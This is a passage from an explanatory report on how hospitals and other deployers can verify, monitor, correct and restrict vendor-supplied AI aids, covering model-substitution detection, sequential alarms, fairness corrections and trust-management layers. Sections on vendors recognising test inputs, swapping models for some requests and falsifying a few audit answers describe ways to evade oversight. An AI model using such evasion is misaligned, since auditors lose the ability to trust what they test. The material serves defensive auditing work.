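A vendor that rents the language model behind its aid from another company can be deceived too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of well-known models, which they found in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model services from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through the official service but about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a gap does not prove the model was different, because an unstable service could also cause it.

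A dishonest provider can make detection harder by switching to a different model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a quantised model supplied 20 percent of the answers, the MMD test detected the substitution no more often than it gave false alarms.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem by examining answers one at a time. The assessor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Different settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that and counts the answers that are still very surprising. In 13 of 16 experiments, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting that a different model had answered 10 percent of 200 requests. Its false alarm rate was at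 most 7 percent for each of 26 apparently honest services.

The method works only for open models because it needs the advertised model's weights. It also completely missed one older release of the same model at that rate, even with 400 requests.

Another difficulty is that honest providers may change a model's settings without changing the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied six existing tests to an open model run in nine legitimate configurations. Every test produced a false accusation in at least one configuration, and the one from Gao and colleagues did so every time the provider switched off the model's reasoning mode. With the paper's own measurements and a single reference configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false accusation rate from 24 to 37 percent, because the larger sample gave stronger evidence of a real but harmless difference.

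Their solution is to list all the permitted configurations in advance and reject the provider's claim only if none of them explains all the evidence. For the same open model, this reduced the rate of false accusations from 69 percent to 1 percent.

This matters most to an assessor who wants to accuse a provider of fraud. A hospital that only wants to know whether its old test results still apply should also care about changes that aren't fraudulent. For example, a model with its reasoning switched off is still the advertised model, but it may make more mistakes.

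### Cheap tests that run all the time

Full tests are too expensive to repeat every hour, so researchers have looked for small signals that shift with almost any change. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and recorded these probabilities. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

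They detected no changes in 19 OpenAI services. This fits an OpenAI employee's statement, quoted by Willison (2023), that "The API does not just change without us telling you." (An API is the interface other software uses to access a model.) Willison noted that the statement did not mention ChatGPT, so a clinic whose staff use the ordinary chatbot can't rely on it.

Only 23 percent of the services on one large gateway returned probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method that needs only the answers. For most inputs, a model at its least random setting starts its answer with the same word every time. For a few inputs, two first words are almost equally likely, and the model uses sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to upset this balance, so that one of the words stops appearing.

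The method uses five such inputs and asks for three answers to each. Three answers to a perfect tie agree by chance a quarter of the time, so one input would not be enough. With five inputs, the three answers to every input match by chance only about once in a thousand checks. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of them redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

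None of these methods shows whether a change is harmful, or even whether it affected the model or only the hardware. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial monitor run by the company where most of them work. The monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. An assessor can therefore use cheap monitoring to decide when to repeat the full set of questions with known answers.

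### Checking after every case

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a hospital tests its aid on new data every month, and each test has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. A sequential test avoids this by keeping one running total of the evidence, which the hospital can inspect after every case.

For example, a hospital accepts that 5 percent of the patients its aid labels low-risk will return within 30 days. It counts each return as an error and wants to know if the rate has risen to 10 percent. The hospital keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplies it by 2 for each error and by 0.947 for each correct answer, and raises the alarm if the total reaches 20.

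Each multiplier is the probability of a result at a 10 percent error rate divided by its probability at a 5 percent error rate. This gives 2 for an error (0.10 / 0.05) and about 0.947 for a correct answer (0.90 / 0.95). After 100 cases with 10 errors, the total is about 8. With 12 errors, it would be about 35, enough to trigger the alarm.

If the true error rate is exactly 5 percent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, or 1, so the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that such a total ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the alarm is set at 20 times the starting value, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, even if the hospital checks after every case forever.

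The guarantee holds only if each new case has at most a 5 percent chance of being an error, whatever has happened so far. The hospital must also choose each multiplier before it knows the outcome, and must not select cases by their results. Cases need not be independent, but a bad flu season that pushes the error rate above 5 percent for a month can cause an alarm even if the rate over the whole year is acceptable.

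If the true rate is 10 percent, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of 0.10 × ln(2) + 0.90 × ln(0.947), or about 0.0207 per case. The alarm comes when the logarithm reaches ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes roughly 3.0 / 0.0207 = 145 cases. This number varies a lot by chance, and in nine runs out of ten it would fall between about 35 and 420.

A smaller increase may never cause an alarm. These multipliers are designed to detect an error rate of 10 percent, so the total tends to shrink if the true rate is 7 percent. The hospital can keep a second total, with multipliers designed for 7 percent, and raise the alarm when the average of the two totals reaches 20. The same guarantee applies to the average.

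The 5 percent figure may be an estimate from a small sample. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) allows for this by comparing a cautious low estimate of the current error rate with a cautious high estimate of the original one. The user can also set how much deterioration to tolerate, so that harmless changes in the patients do not cause an alarm.

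A long period of good performance causes a different problem, because the total becomes tiny and takes many cases to climb back. If the error rate doubles after 3,000 good cases, the alarm will take about 2,600 more. The usual remedy, called CUSUM, is to reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This weakens the guarantee, because enough resets will eventually lead to a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) sets out the general theory, which guarantees that an alarm set to go off when the total reaches c will run for at least c cases on average before a false alarm. An alarm set at 1,000 would detect the doubled error rate after about 330 cases, however long the aid had worked well.

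### When outcomes arrive late

The hospital learns of a return on the day it happens, but has to wait 30 days to know that a patient has not returned. If it updates the total as soon as it learns each result, nearly all the early results will be errors. Five returns in the first week would take the total to 32 and cause an alarm, even if hundreds of other patients were still well at home. The hospital should wait until 30 days after each discharge and then add the results in order of discharge.

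With 10 low-risk patients a day, 145 cases take about 15 days to collect, and with the 30-day wait for returns, the alarm comes about 45 days after the change. Counting only returns within seven days may not be faster. If 2 percent of patients normally return that soon and the rate doubles to 4 percent, a similar test needs about 380 cases, which take 38 days to collect. With the seven-day wait, the total is again 45 days. The fixed test patients can reveal a change to the aid at the next weekly run, so the hospital needs both kinds of check.

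### When the vendor recognises the test

A fixed test set is easy to recognise because the same inputs keep coming back. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could detect known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The vendor of a risk score could likewise store the old scores for the test patients and keep returning them after an update.

Varying details that should not matter, such as names and record numbers, makes stored answers harder to reuse. Holding some test patients in reserve is a stronger defence. At the first assessment, the assessor enters an extra 300 patients and stores their scores. Each month, the assessor re-enters a different 25 of them and compares the new scores with the stored ones. This gives a 93 percent chance of detecting an update that alters 10 percent of scores, and the reserve lasts a year.

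If the vendor recognises only some of the test inputs, averaging over all of them may hide the change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore tests each input separately and combines the results so that a few strong signals can count.

A vendor may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the example of a 400-query fairness audit in which changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. The paper proposes mixing in checks, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows from elsewhere. This works better against widespread falsification than against a few changes. If 40 of the 400 queries are checks and the vendor falsifies two answers at random, the chance that it falsifies at least one check is only 19 percent.

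### Aids retrained at each site

Some aids are designed to change. For example, each health system can adjust the second version of Epic's sepsis model, so one hospital's stored scores don't indicate what another's will be. Every retraining will also change the results on a fixed test set, so an alarm triggered by any difference would be useless.

The assessor can instead set a tolerance, such as no more than 2 percent of test patients crossing the threshold for a telephone call. After each retraining, the hospital checks the new version on recent patients it kept out of the training data and, if the version passes, stores new reference scores. Any change between retrainings is then unexpected. Hospitals that use the same product can also enter the same test patients on the same day. If scores change at every site at once, the vendor has probably released an update, while a change at one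 site suggests a local cause.

Retraining can also make an aid worse because the aid has worked. The nurse's calls prevent some returns, so the new training data will make patients like those she calls look safer than they are. The retrained aid will give them lower scores, and the nurse may stop calling them. Recent outcomes may not reveal this in time, because they have the same bias. A better warning sign is a steady fall in the sickest test patients' scores from one retraining to the next. The hospital can investigate such a fall using its records of whom the nurse called.

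## Correcting or restricting an aid from outside

If an assessor finds that an aid performs badly and the vendor will not change it, the hospital still controls what happens to the scores after they arrive. Its options don't require access to the model, but each fixes only certain faults.

| Option | Data the hospital needs | What the option cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the scores | Scores and outcomes, ideally with a few hundred real cases | Poor ranking |
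| Move the alert threshold | Scores and outcomes, including low scores | Poor ranking |
| Silence repeat alerts | The time of every alert and outcome | Alerts about the wrong patients |
| Exclude a group or a use | Enough real cases in each group or use | The excluded patients' need for some other check |
| Add a second opinion | Both opinions and the outcome for the same cases | Missed cases, if reviewers see only flagged ones |
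| Switch the aid off | Results of care without the aid | The problem that the hospital bought the aid to solve |

### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each predicted probability p with a corrected one, p′:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

The logit of p is its log-odds. The hospital finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to past scores and outcomes, then checks the result on later patients. Changing a moves all the predictions up or down, while changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. If a is −1 and b is 0.8, a prediction of 60 percent becomes 34 percent, and one of 20 percent becomes 11 percent.

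As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. If the ranking is useless, b is close to zero and nearly everyone receives the average risk. This would probably happen with the Duke patients on intravenous-type antibiotics, whom Epic's readmission model ranked barely better than chance.

A single formula can also leave errors uncorrected if the aid overstates risk for young patients and understates it for old ones. The hospital can fit a and b separately for each group that has enough cases. This may improve how patients from different groups are ranked against each other, but not the ranking within a group.

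Recalibration matters most when staff read the number itself. For a simple alert, moving the threshold has the same effect as recalibrating. In the example above, an alert at a corrected risk of 34 percent goes off for the same patients as an alert at an original score of 60 percent.

### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and this trade-off can differ between groups. British police use an algorithm from Cognitec to compare photographs of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of a test with 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images.

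| Ethnicity | Searches with a false match at threshold 0.8 | Searches that found the right person at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The middle column covers searches for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, none of these 3,914 searches produced a false match. But the overall rate of correct matches fell from almost 100 percent with no threshold to 92 percent, and it now differed by ethnicity. With 3,914 independent searches, the 3/n rule would exclude false match rates above about 0.08 percent, but the searches involved only 401 people, so it may exclude only rates above about 0.7 percent.

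Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Those figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, which the police needed to know to judge the trade-off.

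The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, a different system, had better results. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a threshold of 0.6. Computer Weekly reported that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant differences between groups at that setting. The live system uses an algorithm from NEC, so its threshold of 0.6 is not comparable with the 0.8 or 0.9 for Cognitec's algorithm.

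### Whether the alerts are worth having

To choose a threshold, a hospital must decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one real case. Net benefit puts this decision into a formula:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which the hospital would act, where the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. If B is the benefit of acting on a real case and C is the harm of acting on a non-case, then t × B = (1 − t) × C, so C/B = t/(1 − t). The formula therefore counts each false alarm as t/(1 − t) of a real case. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure, which makes t equal to 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent.

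For example, in the 2021 Michigan study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic's first sepsis model flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It therefore had 843 true positives and 6,128 false positives.

| | t = 0.10 | t = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives per patient | 0.0219 | 0.0219 |
| False positives per patient | 0.1594 | 0.1594 |
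| t/(1 − t) | 0.111 | 0.176 |
| Net benefit | +0.0042 | −0.0062 |

A hospital that would act at a 10 percent risk of sepsis accepts up to nine false alarms for each real case, while one that would act only at 15 percent accepts fewer than six. The model gave about 7.3, so the same alerts help the first hospital and harm the second. At the 10 percent threshold, the alerts are worth as much as finding 4.2 septic patients per 1,000 hospitalisations without any false alarms. They break even at a threshold of 12.1 percent, which is the model's positive predictive value.

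An aid should also do better than checking every patient. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* includes this comparison in its method. Among the Michigan patients whom the model did not flag, 5.4 percent had sepsis, so a hospital willing to act at a lower risk than that should check everyone. With the alert threshold at 6, the model is therefore useful only if t is between 5.4 and 12.1 percent.

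Even this range favors the model. If the hospital counts only the 183 flagged septic patients whose antibiotics were late, the break-even point falls to 2.6 percent. The break-even point also depends on the unit of analysis. For Epic's second model, it is 14.5 percent based on Tuttle and colleagues' results with one score per stay, but 4 percent when every hourly prediction is counted separately. The hospital should choose the unit that matches the work an alert causes.

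A hospital that acts whenever the stated risk passes t should recalibrate first. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, any difference between the predicted and true probabilities reduces net benefit.

### Restricting the aid or switching it off

Silencing repeat alerts reduces interruptions but can hide an important alert. If a nurse rightly dismisses an alert at noon and the patient becomes septic at five, an eight-hour silence suppresses the new alert. The hospital can replay its alert log to count such cases, and can let an alert through during the silent period if the score rises sharply.

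Some aids are too inaccurate for one use but good enough for another. Epic's second sepsis model gave many false alarms when predicting sepsis within 12 hours, but one in every four to eight flagged scores was followed by sepsis at some point in the hospital stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that this could be enough for putting a patient on a watch list, so a hospital could stop the urgent alerts and keep the list. If a hospital instead stops using an aid for one group of patients, it must find another way to select them for attention. Otherwise, patients whom the readmission score ranks inaccurately might get no telephone calls.

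Wong and colleagues suggest getting a second opinion through team discussions or a nurse's check at the bedside. Suppose nurses check every patient flagged in the 2021 study, and correctly recognise 80 percent of those with sepsis and 80 percent of those without. The PPV rises from 12 to 35 percent, and far fewer patients receive unnecessary treatment. But the nurses still have to make all 6,971 checks, and the share of septic patients found falls from 33 to 26 percent. Finding the patients the model missed would require checking unflagged patients too.

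British police also have both a trained operator and an investigating officer review every potential match, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, so it did not measure how many false matches the reviewers catch.

If no threshold or restriction gives a positive net benefit, the hospital should switch the alerts off. It may first need to restore checks that staff stopped making because they relied on the aid. If it starts with one ward, it can compare that ward with those that still receive alerts. The hospital can also keep recording the scores without showing them to anyone, so that alerts no longer distort the record of outcomes.

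### Fairness corrections at an Ontario college

Deployers can also adjust an aid's outputs to reduce differences between groups. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods using records from a public college in Ontario. The college uses purchased software to predict which new students will not finish their programme in the time allowed, and advisers offer help to those it flags. Staff can see little of how the software builds its models.

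The researchers could not experiment on the operational system, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's data. They treated the replica as a vendor's product that nobody could inspect, query or retrain. They adjusted for age, gender and residency separately, and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of training. The table gives the results for residency, with domestic students first and international students second.

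| Method | What it does | Students flagged | Non-completers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Uses the calibrated scores | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
| GetFair | Looks for a better single threshold | 21% / 8% | 50% / 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates each group separately | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions to favour one group | 29% / 8% | 38% / 58% |
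| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions with a high estimated bias | 24% / 9% | 44% / 55% |
| Bias mitigation | Changes predictions that seem to depend on group membership | 24% / 4% | 44% / 77% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets each group's threshold to flag about half its members | 53% / 56% | 16% / 9% |

Two methods, reject option and bias mitigation, widened the gap in flags. The researchers' versions of both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the replica already flagged them less often and missed more of those who needed help. Bias mitigation took another 706 of them off the advisers' list. When the researchers set reject option to favour the group with more flags, the gap shrank from 16 points to 9. It then missed 46 percent of the international non-completers, fewer than before, and 50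 percent of the domestic ones, more than before. The same change to bias mitigation altered no predictions.

The ordinary calibration that came before these methods also had a side effect, widening the gap in missed non-completers between domestic and international students from 4 points to more than 12. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.860 to 0.863. A deployer that recalibrates scores therefore needs to reconsider its threshold at the same time.

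McConvey and colleagues call corrections "fairness theatre" when they improve the figures on a dashboard while students face the same errors or worse ones. In their clearest example, modification with bias scores almost equalised the shares of successful men and women whom the replica wrongly flagged, but only by flagging far fewer people. The share of non-completers it missed rose from 56 to 84 percent among women and from 41 to 73 percent among men.

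They doubt that any adjustment of outputs can make up for the choice of inputs, training data and outcome. The college, for example, counts transferring to another institution as failure. Small groups are another problem. Only 42 students in the test data had "unknown" gender, and the apparent improvement for them under reject option came from four changed predictions.

These results are stronger evidence against the particular settings than against correction in general. Group-balanced conformal prediction would overwhelm the advisers because the researchers set it to flag half of each group. They did not try a target of about 18 percent, which would have kept the total number of flags the same. They also assumed that the college could not query the model, so their version of bias mitigation had to rely on a surrogate. A college with an account on the real system could test matched pairs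 instead. Equal flag rates may also be the wrong aim, since the published rates imply that about 34 percent of domestic students and 16 percent of international students did not complete on time.

### The case for correcting anyway

New York City's public hospitals had more success with two models in their record system, one for asthma and one for readmission. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, set separate thresholds for each racial or ethnic group in the asthma model and for each type of insurance in the readmission model. They counted a correction as successful if it brought differences in sensitivity below 5 percentage points, reduced accuracy by less than 10 percent and changed the number of alerts by less than 20 percent. Separate thresholds met all three conditions, but another method, called reject option, did not.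 The limit on alerts ruled out corrections that equalize sensitivity by flagging half of all patients or almost none.

Leaving the scores alone can also lead to bad advice. *Designing equitable algorithms* considers a diabetes model that does not use race and ethnicity, although risk differs between groups. Some Asian, Black and Hispanic patients would be advised against screening that would benefit them, and some white patients would be sent for screening that was not worthwhile. A deployer that cannot retrain the model can reduce such errors by recalibrating the scores separately for each group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* likewise says that correcting a model's outputs is often appropriate when the model itself cannot be changed, as with a vendor's model.

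However, separate thresholds can't fix a poor ranking within a group. Suppose the readmission score flags 60 percent of returning patients with private insurance but only 45 percent of those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Lowering the Medicaid threshold can raise that group's rate to 60 percent, but if the score ranks those patients badly, the nurse will have to make many more unnecessary calls. If she has no time for them, the hospital must raise the other threshold and miss more of the privately insured patients who will return. Before adopting separate thresholds, the hospital should count the missed returns and unnecessary calls they would cause in each group.

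## Keeping the decision to trust outside the vendor's system

A hospital that can restrict an aid or switch it off still has to decide when to do so, and when to lift the restriction. Suppose it bases that decision on a dashboard in the vendor's software, which shows a green light while the readmission score is "performing as expected". The vendor chooses what counts as expected, and an update that breaks the score may also break the dashboard.

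Trust management is the general name for the rules, records and mechanisms used to decide how far staff may rely on the aid. It is safer if these do not depend on the aid or its vendor for data, logic or enforcement.

### Origins in computer security and control engineering

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The operating system that had to keep them apart came from outside suppliers, and the Air Force could not certify it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that every known team of testers hired to break into such systems had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure, because the team might have missed a flaw.

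The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data. It has to meet three conditions: every attempt goes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify completely. A hospital can verify a small program that decides whether a nurse sees a complex aid's output, even if it can never verify the aid itself.

Anderson also rejected adding security to a finished system, because a malicious user could take control of the operating system underneath. A hospital's trust layer is such an addition. It can control which outputs reach the nurse, but it can't stop the aid from misusing patient data on the vendor's servers.

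Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy introduced the term "trust management" in *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996). They pointed out that a digital certificate shows who holds a cryptographic key, but not whether an application should trust that key for a particular purpose. In their system, PolicyMaker, the application sends each request to a separate engine, along with the requester's credentials and the local policy, and proceeds only if the engine approves. Each organisation writes its own policy, so a company could let one key sign purchase orders for up to $500 alone and up to $5,000 with a second signature.

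A hospital can likewise tie permission to a use, such as setting the order of telephone calls, instead of to the vendor's name. Unlike PolicyMaker, where an extra credential can only add permissions, the hospital's rule must also be able to remove them, because new evidence about an aid may be bad.

Control engineers use a related design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over if a monitor detects that the machine is close to a dangerous state. The monitor can measure the danger directly, for example from the machine's speed or tilt. A hospital usually has to wait up to 30 days to find out whether a single readmission score was wrong, so it has to use the record of earlier cases to decide whether to trust the score.

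### The working parts

A trust layer needs five parts. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the nurse can skip the phone call to patients whom the readmission score labels low-risk.

| Part | What the hospital uses | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Its own copy of every score, with the time, inputs and version | Leaving the only copy with the vendor |
| Reliability record | Counts of right and wrong labels for each type of patient | Pooling a ward where the aid works with one where it does not |
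| Written rule | The nurse may skip the call if the aid is very probably right at least 90 percent of the time | Choosing the 90 percent after seeing the results |
| Enforcement point | The program that builds the call list, which uses the label only where the rule allows it | Showing the label on another screen |
| Fallback | Calling every patient, in order of discharge | Never practising it |

Enforcement is often the hardest part. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI have models from the company that supplies their record system, so the scores, the screens and the record of outcomes may all be in one vendor's software. The hospital can copy the scores out every night and build the call list itself. But if the nurse can still open the score in the patient's record, some decisions will bypass the rule, and the layer will fail the first condition for a reference monitor.

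The fallback also affects where to set the threshold. If the hospital has enough nurses to call everyone, it loses little by requiring more than 90 percent. If calling everyone means the sickest patients wait three days, a lower figure may be safer.

### A reliability record with the beta distribution

Suppose the aid labelled 50 surgical patients low-risk, and 47 of them did not return within 30 days. The simplest estimate of its reliability is 47/50, or 0.94, but with only 50 cases, this estimate could be quite far off by chance. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes how likely each possible value of the true reliability is, given the cases so far.

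The hospital can start from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each right label adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b. After 47 right and 3 wrong, the distribution is Beta(48, 4), and its mean is:

a / (a + b) = 48/52 ≈ 0.92

For a permission, the lower bound matters more than the mean. The 5th percentile of Beta(48, 4), which any spreadsheet can calculate, is 0.855. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95 percent probability that the true reliability is above this value. A rule that requires a lower bound of 0.90 would refuse permission here, although the mean is above 0.90.

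| Record | Mean | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 47 right, 3 wrong | 0.923 | 0.855 |
| 94 right, 6 wrong | 0.931 | 0.886 |
| 188 right, 12 wrong | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| 47 right, 3 wrong, at half weight | 0.907 | 0.803 |
| 47 right, 3 wrong, at one-fifth weight | 0.867 | 0.683 |
| No cases | 0.500 | 0.050 |

The first three rows have the same share of correct labels, but only the third has enough cases to pass. In the next two rows, the hospital discounts old evidence by multiplying both counts by a weight below 1.

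Discounting old cases matters when an aid gets worse slowly. Suppose an aid labels 100 patients a month, is right 94 percent of the time for ten months, and then drops to 80 percent. After the eleventh month, a record that counts every case equally has 1,020 right out of 1,100 and a lower bound of 0.913, so the permission stands. If the hospital halves the weight of the old cases every month, the record is equivalent to 174 right out of 200. The lower bound is then 0.825, and the permission ends.

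But halving the weight of older labels every month also limits how much evidence can build up. With 100 labels a month, the weighted total never exceeds 200, and an aid that is right 94 percent of the time only just passes. With 50 labels a month, the same aid would normally fail however long it had worked well. The hospital should discount older labels more slowly for types of patient it rarely sees.

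If the scores for the fixed test patients show that the vendor has changed the model, the old cases are evidence about a different product. The strictest response is to erase the record, which returns the lower bound to 0.05. The aid then needs 28 right labels in a row to pass again, or 45 labels with one wrong, plus 30 days for the last outcomes to arrive. If the test patients' scores hardly moved, the hospital might keep the old cases at one-fifth weight. That fraction is a judgement, so the hospital should write it into the rule before any model change.

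A record collected during a restriction can mislead, because the nurse's calls to low-risk patients prevent some returns and make the labels look more accurate. One remedy is to restore the permission for a random tenth of the low-risk patients first and count only their outcomes.

### The assurance case behind the rule

The number of correct labels supports the permission only if several other conditions hold, such as that the hospital tested the same model it now uses. An assurance case sets out these conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Defense Department, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true.

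Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, adds that the argument depends on who has to be convinced. A hospital board deciding whether to permit a use needs different evidence from a vendor deciding whether the product will make money. The board's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The low-risk label is right at least 90 percent of the time for surgical patients | 188 of the last 200 labels were right | Some patients may have returned to another hospital |
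| The aid is still the one the hospital tested | The test patients' scores have not changed | A change that affects only rare cases could go unnoticed |
| The nurse skips calls only where the rule allows it | The call list matches the log | The record system still displays the score |
| Patients are safe without the aid | The ward worked from the fallback list for a week | It was a quiet week |

The third column is for checking whether a doubt could overturn the decision. Suppose the hospital cannot trace 4 of the 188 patients whose labels it counted as right. If all four returned to another hospital, only 184 labels were right, the lower bound falls from 0.905 to 0.88, and the permission should end. The hospital could find out whether they did by making four telephone calls.

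*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) explains why such doubts deserve as much attention as the results. Trust that comes from watching a system's behaviour is "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". It requires accurate test data that resemble the cases to come, conditions that have changed very little since the test, and a measure that captures what the system is supposed to do. The last requirement is easy to overlook. A low-risk label counts as right if the patient stays out of hospital, even when the patient was in pain at home and a call would have helped.

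Kapusta and colleagues make assurance conditional on continued checks. For each doubt, the hospital can specify an event, such as a change in the test scores, that suspends the permission until someone has reviewed the case.

### A proposal for mobile networks

The hospital above has one decision aid, but a mobile network may have dozens that come from several vendors and rely on one another. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026), a July proposal from the equipment maker Ericsson, considers one vendor's AI agent that takes advice from another vendor's tool, for example on how to tilt antennas. If the second vendor finds that its tool has become unreliable and restricts it, the first vendor's agent has no way to detect this and keeps following the advice.

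Under the proposal, every tool would have a public trust state and a score that starts at 100. Penalties would reduce the score if, for example, the tool's advice drifts from approved settings or the network performs worse after a change. A new tool must spend at least seven days in a learning period before it can become trusted.

| State | When a trusted tool enters it | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|
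| Monitored | Score below 70 | Everything, under closer observation |
| Restricted | Score below 50, after at least 24 hours of monitoring | Read data only |
| Revoked | Score below 20, after at least 4 more hours | Nothing |

The waiting periods prevent a brief disturbance from shutting down a useful tool, but a trusted tool normally keeps full powers for at least 24 hours after its score collapses, unless the agents that use it choose to stop. Under the default weights, no single type of penalty can remove more than 30 points, so a tool with a score of 100 can't fall below 70 on one type of evidence, however bad. A hospital that combines evidence into a score should therefore add absolute limits, such as suspending the aid after any confirmed mix-up of two patients' records.

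Sharma and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 15 agents and 30 tools.

| Arrangement | Delay before other vendors know | Services affected per fault |
|---|---|---|
| No trust management | 3 hours on average | 7.7 |
| Each vendor monitors its own tools | 33 minutes on average | 3.8 |
| Direct links between each pair of vendors | 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 3.2 |
| The proposed standard | 0.055 seconds on average | 3.0 |

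The delays are assumed, not measured on a working network, so the simulation mainly shows what would follow if those assumptions were right. The last column is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as the delay multiplied by how often agents call the tool, but at the simulated rate of two calls a minute, a delay of 0.055 seconds would give almost zero, not 3.0.

The results suggest that most of the benefit comes from sharing warnings in any form, since simple direct links did nearly as well as the standard. The standard's main advantage is that it takes less work. Five vendors would need ten direct links, but only five implementations of a common format.

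Under the proposal, the decision to trust still depends partly on the vendor, because each vendor scores its own tools. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have an incentive to under-report their own faults and over-report their competitors'. They suggest signed evidence and outside auditors as future work. A network operator could avoid some of the problem by keeping its own record of what happened after each piece of advice, as the hospital does.

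### KYA, a trust layer for AI agents

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) presents working open-source software from Veldt Labs that gives the deployer more control. The software, whose name stands for "Know Your Agents", is designed for AI agents that act by calling tools, such as a group of agents that check documents and review loan applications at a bank.

An action gate examines what an agent is about to do, and can allow it, block it, remove sensitive data, slow it down or send it to a person for review. KYA also keeps a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry with a secret key. If anyone alters an old entry without the key, the codes no longer match. The deployer holds the key, so a vendor cannot secretly rewrite the log, but the deployer could. A court or outside assessor would therefore want a copy of the latest code regularly deposited with someone else.

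Customers can also receive signed updates to the weights that KYA uses to score risk. An update can make a customer's settings stricter than the platform's defaults but never looser. Someone who stole the signing key could cause a lot of unnecessary blocking, but could not use these updates to let through anything the defaults would block. The platform's administrator can still loosen the defaults.

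In the developer's own tests, KYA took a median of 7.3 milliseconds to record an event in a common type of database and handled about 1,800 operations a second with 20 processes writing at once. It blocked or flagged 1,068 of 1,200 attacks generated with two public testing kits, or 89 percent. An agent can still carry out an action that KYA only flags, so KYA stopped fewer than 89 percent of the attacks.

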